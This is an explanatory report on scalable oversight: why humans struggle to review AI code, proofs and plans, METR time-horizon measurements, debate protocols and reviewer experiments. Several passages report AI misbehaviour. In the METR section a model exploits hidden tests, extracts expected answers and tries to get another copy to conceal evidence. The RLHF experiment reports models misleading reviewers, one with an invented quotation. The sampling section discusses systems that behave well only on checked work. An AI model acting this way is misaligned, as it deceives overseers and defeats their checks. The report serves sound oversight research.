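# AI behaviour that humans cannot readily review: code, planning, science, business operation and communication between models

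## What it means to review an AI system's work

Reviewing an AI system's work means examining it and deciding whether it is correct and safe, and whether it is what someone asked for. AI systems now write software, prove theorems, run experiments and send messages to one another, often faster than anyone can read the results. Some of their output is hard for specialists to follow, however long they spend on it. AI safety researchers have worried for about a decade about how people could supervise such work.

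In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" programme to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its statement of the research problem gives a standard example of work that humans cannot readily review, in which a future system proposes a million lines of extremely complicated code in a new programming language it has invented. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code followed instructions or was safe to run. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) made the same point about "millions of lines" of novel code and described humans as "weak supervisors" of such models. Its experiments imitated this relation by having a small model supervise a larger one.

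Work as long as that in OpenAI's example seems to exist already. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had used its model Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about the prime numbers) from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But the proof was in Lean, a language designed by people, in which a small program verifies every step. If the report is right, nobody had to read 17 million lines to learn that the proof is valid. The invented language in OpenAI's example therefore probably matters more than the number of lines.

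The problem is older than the programme. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016) called it scalable oversight and explained it with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would be trained on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so training relies on easier checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can do well on those by sweeping the dirt under a rug. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) put more weight on the limits of people's understanding than on their lack of time. He argued that AI systems take on harder tasks as they progress, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. Leike soon afterwards co-led the superalignment team, and "scalable oversight"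 now covers any method meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not evaluate unaided.

OpenAI's announcement of the programme, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, listed a search for problematic behaviour and a separate search for "problematic internals", meaning the computations inside the network. This report covers only behaviour, which includes the code, proofs, plans and messages a system produces and the record of what an agent did. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools, such as running code. A model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, also counts as output because a person can read it. Whether that text faithfully reflects the model's internal computations is a question about internals.

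Some of the behaviour that people struggle to review is emergent, meaning here that it rests on an ability that nobody predicted or specifically trained. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) applied the word to abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On some tasks, including arithmetic, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model must get all ten digits of an answer right to score at all, it succeeds about 11% of the time at 80% accuracy per digit (0.8 to the tenth power) and about 60% of the time at 95%, so a steady improvement looks like a leap.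 I don't expect this dispute to matter much to reviewers, who are as unprepared for a smooth improvement that nobody plotted as for a sudden one.

### Four routes of checking

Inspection means reading the work and following its reasoning, as a teacher does when checking a pupil's long division line by line. It is the most demanding kind of review because the reviewer must understand each step.

In an outcome test, a reviewer checks the results without examining how they were produced. Anyone can check a plumber's repair by running the tap. Leike's example was chess, where a spectator who doesn't understand the strategy can still see who won. But the test covers only the results that were checked, so finding no leak today is poor evidence that the joint will survive a winter.

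A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program verifies each step. This is a little like a Sudoku app that rejects any digit that breaks the rules. If the app accepts a full grid, the grid is right, and nobody needs to know how the player found it. The program cannot check whether the formal statement means what the person intended, so somebody still has to read the statement.

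In delegated review, another AI system does the reading and a person relies on its report. For example, someone might paste a forty-page lease into a chatbot, ask for the unusual clauses and sign based on the answer. Leike had a more careful version in mind, in which an assistant points to a line of code and names an input that makes it go wrong, and the person then confirms the bug. The person checks only what the assistant reports, so this does not catch bugs that the assistant overlooked. Leike also conceded that it soon becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant, because its own task becomes one that people cannot evaluate directly.

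### Why review fails

The simplest reason AI work is hard to review is its volume. Someone who reads a line of code every ten seconds needs about 2,800 hours to read a million lines, which is well over a year of full-time work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents typically work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

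Adding reviewers helps with a large volume of work only if the work can be divided. In defining a long task, METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which a thousand people could share. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The same presumably applies to review, so different people can check separate short proofs, but someone has to understand the whole of an interdependent codebase.

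Adding reviewers does not help if none of them knows enough to judge the work. A TIME profile of Leike imagined a chief executive who asks GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, how to maximise her company's profits and receives a plan too complex for her to evaluate. Even experts can miss errors in ordinary material. Leike remarked that people are not very good at finding all the bugs in code, which is why so much code is buggy.

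The invented programming language suggests a worse problem than a shortage of experts. If a system reasons in concepts that people do not have, no expert can review its work until someone works out those concepts. It is much less clear how often current systems do this than how often they produce too much to read.

Reviewers can judge work they don't understand by its outcome, provided the outcome arrives in time to be useful. For economic policy it often doesn't, and Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good. Choosing a research direction presents the same problem. In TIME's example, the chief executive's profits might soar whether the plan is honest or the model is manipulating her to gain power for itself, so the early results would not help her decide.

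Work can also take a shape that looks right to whoever checks it. No intent to deceive is necessary, since training that rewards approval favours whatever earns approval. In June 2026 METR (2026) described such behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, during tests of its software skills. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score it; in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and added that a cleaner record from a future model could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication,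 though METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

Reviewers can still use sampling when there is too much work to read in full. A reviewer who reads a random twentieth of work that is merely careless learns a good deal about the rest. But if a system can tell which work its supervisors are able to check, and behaves well only on that work, they learn little about the rest by checking it. The danger then is false approval, which is a reviewer's acceptance of work that is wrong or harmful.

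### METR's time horizon

The usual yardstick for how long a task AI can manage is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

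p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks lengthen. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which for β = 1 comes to a quarter of h. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR measured in spring 2026, shows about that gap: some 16 hours at 50%, as Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, reports, and 4 hours at 80% according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

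The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how many hours it would take a competent person who is new to the project. People often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended.

The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the result as about one human working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling every 3.6 months. I'd treat the week as a rough figure, because Faisal's article is a press account of another press account, a report by The Information.

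METR needed the update because it had too few tasks that the newest models failed, and a model's limit can't be found without such tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, added in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was labelling estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

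Then came GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon depended mostly on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

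METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Part of its difficulty was reviewing the runs. An automatic score tests the outcome, and this model had found ways to pass without doing the task, so METR had to use other methods. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several people then check the flagged runs. In theory, the thousand or so runs in an evaluation take about a day, but the whole process, including repairs to the testing equipment, takes at least one to two weeks.

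*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, including tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that human time is an inconsistent measure of difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 raises the difficulty much less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend therefore seems fairly solid, but any single model's time horizon seems much less reliable.

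Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance. This caveat is important for reviewers because an agent working at its 50% horizon gets half its tasks wrong, and someone has to identify the failures.

Horizons are also far shorter in everyday work. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Naam uses company data of this kind to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that the famous charts are wrong. I think that goes too far, since METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. But the gap is large and matters directly for review. METR built its original suite from tasks that a program can score, which leaves out much of the work that is hardest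 to check. The November update adds some of that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful.

A time horizon also doesn't measure how long a person needs to check the finished work. Where the only way to check a task is to do it again, a week-long task takes a week to review. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that week would become a working month in about eight months. People can keep up only where checking the work takes much less time than producing it.

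## Theory: when checking is easier than producing

A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but the finished grid takes only a minute or two to check. The checker confirms that each row, column and box contains every digit once, and does not need to know how the solver found the solution. The gap between solving and checking is far larger for factorisation. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that its makers kept secret. Recovering those primes with the best published methods would take ordinary computers longer than anyone could wait, but a laptop can confirm a proposed pair with one multiplication.

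Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems need, puts both puzzles in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question x belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate y that is short and quick to check. In symbols, the answer to x is yes exactly when

there is a y such that H(x, y) = 1

where H is the checking procedure. "Short" and "quick" mean that the length of y and the running time of H grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. For a Sudoku, x is the printed puzzle and y is the completed grid. The smaller class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in such "polynomial" time without any certificate. Nearly all specialists believe that NP contains problems that P does not, but nobody has proved it, so even the general claim that checking is easier than producing remains a conjecture.

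*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the complexity classes P and NP as an analogy for supervising AI. P corresponds to tasks people can do themselves, and NP to tasks they can't do but can judge from the result, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

For a problem in NP, a certificate is guaranteed only when the answer is "yes". An input on which a program fails certifies that the program has a bug. The claim that it has no bug, which is what reviewers mostly want to establish, covers every input, so successful runs on some inputs don't prove it. A program that reads just 100 bits has about 10^30 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

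Many questions about real work have no certificate of either kind. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, separates bounded checks from unbounded ones in university mathematics. A student can test a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it back, even if she could never have found it herself. Substitution can't show whether the equation was the right one to solve, which depends on, for example, whether a population grows exponentially or levels off. Osano argues that judging this takes nearly as much skill as doing the work, and often more, because avoiding a plausible error is easier than spotting one. The argument is conceptual and concerns students, but a manager who approves an AI system's forecast faces much the same difficulty.

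### Strategies, programs and the worst case

A plan that has to work against an opponent is harder to check than a Sudoku solution. To show that a strategy wins, its author must show that it has a first move and that, after every possible reply, it has another move that still leads to a win, and so on to the end of the game. If the opponent has ten possible replies at each of ten turns, the strategy has to cover ten billion lines of play, and one game, however impressive, shows only one of them.

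Questions of this form belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes finding perfect play in any game of polynomial length and counting an enormous collection whose members are each easy to recognise. Nobody knows of short certificates for the hardest problems in PSPACE. If they had them, NP and PSPACE would be equal, which few specialists believe.

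Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a reviewer had a procedure for telling whether any given program ever prints a certain password. She could take any program, switch off its output, and add an instruction at the end to print the password. The altered program would print the password if and only if the original finishes, so her procedure would also tell her whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The theorem applies to every algorithm, so handing the review to a more capable AI system doesn't avoid this limit.

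Both results concern the worst case, and particular AI-written strategies and programs can still be easy to check. Take a game in which two players in turn remove one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can win by taking one counter, then removing 4 − k counters each time the opponent removes k. The opponent can play 243 different sequences of replies, but there is no need to check each one. The pile is a multiple of four after each of the first player's turns, so the opponent can never take the last counter. The strategy is easy to check because it has a structure and its author has stated it.

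The same holds for programs written together with a proof. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but not one that accepts a program only if it comes with a valid proof. Such a procedure rejects some sound programs because they lack a proof, but it never accepts a program without the stated property. The producer, who is usually better placed to explain why the work is right, must supply the proof, and a machine can check it if it is written in a proof language such as Lean.

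Somebody must still choose which property to prove. Suppose a reviewer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the request, since an empty list is in order. She also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A careful person can write down everything that matters about sorting in two lines. Nobody has a comparable specification for "a good economic policy" or "a harmless assistant", so for those tasks there is no precise claim to prove.

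### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate to let a limited judge settle questions whose answers have no short certificate. Two AI models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which model said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each model for winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of beaches, weather and prices. The debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, and a debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses. If both play well, each chooses the strongest available argument at every step,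 so where the path ends is evidence about the whole tree.

A counting problem shows this narrowing. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20 (about a million). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and she correctly says 43,390. That commits her to 38,636 in the upper half, one more than the true count, so Bob disputes the upper half. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After 20 such steps the dispute concerns one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done only some subtraction and one easy test, and doubling the range would add only one step.

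In principle, each extra turn of argument lets the judge settle a wider range of questions. In the formulas below, q is the question and H is a judge limited to polynomial time.

| What the judge works from | The answer is yes when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One model's proposal x | there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| A proposal x and the strongest objection y | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
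| A debate of polynomial length | there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z … | PSPACE |

The last row is the main theorem of *AI safety via debate*. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal debaters produce the right answer. The proof is short because the alternation of "there is" and "for every" has the form of a debate, in which one side chooses the proposals and the other chooses the objections.

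Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how debate might work for a large pull request. A reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version number without reading the pull request.

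Polynomial time is a generous allowance for a human judge, since even the year or more of reading in a million lines of code falls well within it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, therefore counted how many bits the judge has to read. They treat a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the two values that feed it. For a circuit with s gates this takes at most

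log₂(s) + 3 bits

which is 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. They also proved that debates in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can settle essentially all of PSPACE. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, which allows some extra advice for each input length.)

This result is probably the strongest theoretical reason to hope that review can keep up with output, since the amount a person must read hardly grows with the size of the work. But that amount is measured in bits, and a person may need a long time to understand what one bit refers to. The result also assumes that the judge never errs on the final point. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and called their complexity results "analogies only". They considered it an empirical question whether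 lying is harder than refuting a lie, and researchers later studied it in trials with people and with model judges.

All these theorems make an even stronger assumption about the debaters, that they have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where Alice's error is. A laptop can play Bob's part in a debate about the number of primes below 2^20. A debate about the number below 2^200 would need only 200 steps, but nobody could play it, because no computer can count those primes.

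### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, when human debaters argued over physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors, because a reliable test that works without finding the factors shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks some number X, and makes two separate claims, that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. One of those claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about where the factors lie, and a series of such answers would factor the number. She can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere,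 and her opponent can say the same about her proof that the test is reliable.

Barnes and Christiano conceded that a judge might see through this trick, because people know that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments worried them more. In these, the debater chooses a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever she likes, without ever knowing which of them are false.

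The judge then sees a long argument in which nearly every step is correct. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge examines ten at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the error. Honest arguments can look just as long and fragile. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano laid out, less than half of the argument tree contained about 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

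They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can justify far less than PSPACE. If the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is NP with a checker that may use random numbers. Debate then covers little more than problems like Sudoku, where a proposed solution is easy to check. With enough computing power to check every step, the two sides could write out their proofs in full and have a model read them. An expert can also be rightly confident of many things she couldn't prove in a form a layperson could follow.

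### Prover-estimator debate

A 2024 debate protocol avoided obfuscation by requiring the full argument in writing. For code, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance, which would require most of the work that debate was meant to save. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate, which still narrows the argument but changes what the critic has to do.

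The prover, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true instead of naming the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that sub-claim until a human judges the last one. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly. In each round, the protocol also checks Bob's new estimates against his previous one. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice can recover what she lost earlier when Bob lied.

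Suppose Alice is dishonest and makes ten sub-claims. One is false, but she doesn't know which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, and Alice is now at a disadvantage because she can't find it.

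This is useful only if an honest Alice can still win, which requires assuming that she knows the answers to her own sub-claims and that her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. Overturning the majority would take flaws in a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4. For a single-level argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, ρ is 1,000. Training is practical when ρ is low. With ten sub-claims a round and five rounds, a critic who challenges at random would catch a hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. At ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful signal after roughly 1,000.

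The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it excludes much of mathematics and perhaps much software, where one wrong character can matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and their own protocol for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For code, Alice would have to supply enough tests that no single one was decisive.

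The guarantee against a dishonest Alice does not need stability, but it holds only on average over questions, so the verdict in any single debate could still be wrong. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, yet the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good Bob exists. Its method of constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so actual training would have to find him some other way. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three additional authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026. The result removes an objection that had looked fatal to debate in principle, but it is not yet known whether real code reviews or scientific arguments are stable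 enough to benefit.

### Sampling and interactions

Without a critic to point out faults, a reviewer can still read items at random. Suppose that one item in 1,000 is faulty and she recognises every fault she reads. She needs to read about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, because the chance of finding none in n items is 0.999^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. If she notices only half the faults she reads, she needs about 6,000 items.

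The total amount of work hardly affects these figures. In a million lines of code with faults at that rate, reading 3,000 random lines at ten seconds each takes about eight hours, while reading all of them would take 2,800. Sampling can therefore quickly show that a body of work is careless, but it does little to repair it, since about 1,000 lines are faulty and the reader has probably seen only about three of them.

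A single hidden fault, such as one deliberate back door in a large codebase, is much harder to find. If it lies somewhere among 10,000 items, reading m of them at random finds it with probability m/10,000, so a 95% chance requires reading 9,500. A reader who notices only half of the faults she reads has a 50% chance of finding it even if she reads every item. She needs five complete readings to exceed 95%, assuming that each gives her an independent 50% chance of noticing it.

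These calculations treat items as separate, but components that are each correct can still fail together. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components. At a minute per pair, checking all 45 pairs among ten components takes 45 minutes, while checking all 499,500 pairs among a thousand takes about four years of full-time work. A thousand components also form more than 166 million groups of three.

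Engineers reduce the number of pairs to check by restricting which parts may affect one another. If the 1,000 components sit in 100 modules of ten, and modules interact only through defined interfaces, a reviewer has to check 4,500 pairs inside modules and 4,950 pairs of modules, about a fiftieth of the original total. This reduction would be lost if an AI system wrote working code that ignored the module boundaries.

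The work of reviewing paperwork can grow in a similar way. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) notes that a patent examiner compares each claim in an application with each earlier document the application cites, so the number of comparisons is the number of claims times the number of citations. An application with 50 claims and 80 citations requires 4,000 comparisons, and doubling both numbers raises the total to 16,000.

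Naito's broader model multiplies the number of submissions by the time each one needs and calculates when this load will exceed the reviewers' available hours. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years, which is the time the load takes to double. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. The model is uncalibrated and covers fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone may submit and no mechanical check settles correctness. Its arithmetic still shows why hiring more reviewers is a weak answer to compound growth.

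### When errors become rare

Naito argues that more accurate AI can make review harder, even though it leaves fewer faults to catch. Rarer faults take longer to find. At one fault in 10,000 items, a reader who never misses a fault must check about 30,000 items for a 95% chance of finding one, ten times as many as at one in 1,000. People may also become worse at the task. Naito cites research in which human inspectors missed rare targets disproportionately often, and separate work suggesting that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI system improves.

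A lower detection rate doesn't by itself mean that more errors get through. If a model's error rate falls tenfold, reviewers who used to miss 5% of errors would have to miss more than half before the number of undetected errors rose. That could happen, but the total can rise much more easily if the volume of work also grows. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the rate of harmful approvals per application, so total harmful approvals rise by half. The rare-error argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how much assurance human review adds than as a claim that accurate systems do more harm.

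An institution can measure the effect by planting known errors in the work and counting how many its reviewers catch, as Naito recommends for periodic audits. Planting errors also makes faults more frequent, which may help keep reviewers attentive. But it measures detection only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

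## Experiments with human reviewers

Experimenters need to know which work is faulty to measure how often people approve it. They usually pick tasks with known answers, hide those answers from the reviewers and check the reviewers' verdicts against them. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, while the false approval rate is the share of faulty work that reviewers accept. If nine-tenths of the work is sound, a reviewer who approves everything is 90% accurate but has a false approval rate of 100%.

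### Answers trained to win approval

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's answers harder to judge. For a reading task, they hired 35 people on Upwork, a freelancing site, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each reviewer had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a two-choice question, given its argument and a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words). For a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a Python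 program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests. The reviewers judged answers to 250 questions per task from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on chatbot comparisons made by users of a public website. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

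| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | False approvals, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly got more answers right after training. With the first reward model, the reviewers on the reading task did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the reviewers' mistakes, because the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

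The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up inspecting the code and relied on testing its output. Some of these programs passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's, yet it passed every test its reviewer wrote. In the reading task, the trained model supported one wrong answer with an invented quotation full of statistics, and the reviewer cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

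When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model got better at the tasks and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, but a later examination of their code raised doubts about whether ordinary RLHF has the same flaw.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They estimate that the model therefore could not have worked out the right answer to 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, and its accuracy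 rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues' replication covered only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human reviews. Even when they cut the stories again, the newer model, which could reason before answering, did not lose accuracy in training, so the missing text was not the whole cause of the earlier loss. Wen and colleagues told them that the omission was deliberate, because real raters often lack information too, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention it.

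The finding that people with three minutes and the passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers still stands. It is much less certain that normal RLHF would have produced such answers. The faulty set-up rewarded a model for arguments that its grader could not check. The future supervisors whom scalable oversight is meant to help would be in the same position as that grader, so the experiment is probably better evidence about them than about how companies trained chatbots in 2024.

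### Reviewing with an AI critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that comments on faults in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so that the researchers knew where each bug was. They also asked the contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then reviewed the altered code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

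CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors without them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that a second contractor preferred the assisted review to the unassisted one more than 60% of the time.

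However, the reviews people wrote with CriticGPT's help were no more complete than those CriticGPT wrote alone. The people mostly helped by deleting comments about bugs that did not exist. The assisted reviews still contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than reviews by people alone, and OpenAI acknowledged that contractors sometimes made mistakes after reading about an imaginary bug.

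McAleese and colleagues found that the unaided contractors did so poorly mainly because they made fewer comments. The second reason was missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of some of the bugs. So a good part of the critic's advantage seems to have been thoroughness, which people could in principle match if they were paid for the extra hours.

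The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with its comment, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. In a separate check without comments, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. The 6% is a rough measure of how often an answer that one paid reviewer rated flawless has what another considers a serious fault.

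The code in the CriticGPT tests was short and in a single file, and each bug could be pointed out in one place. When OpenAI later described a newer code reviewer, it wrote that the earlier research was for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical deployment.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

A person who relies on an AI reviewer may pass along its mistakes. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Experimenters can measure it by planting errors in the machine's advice.

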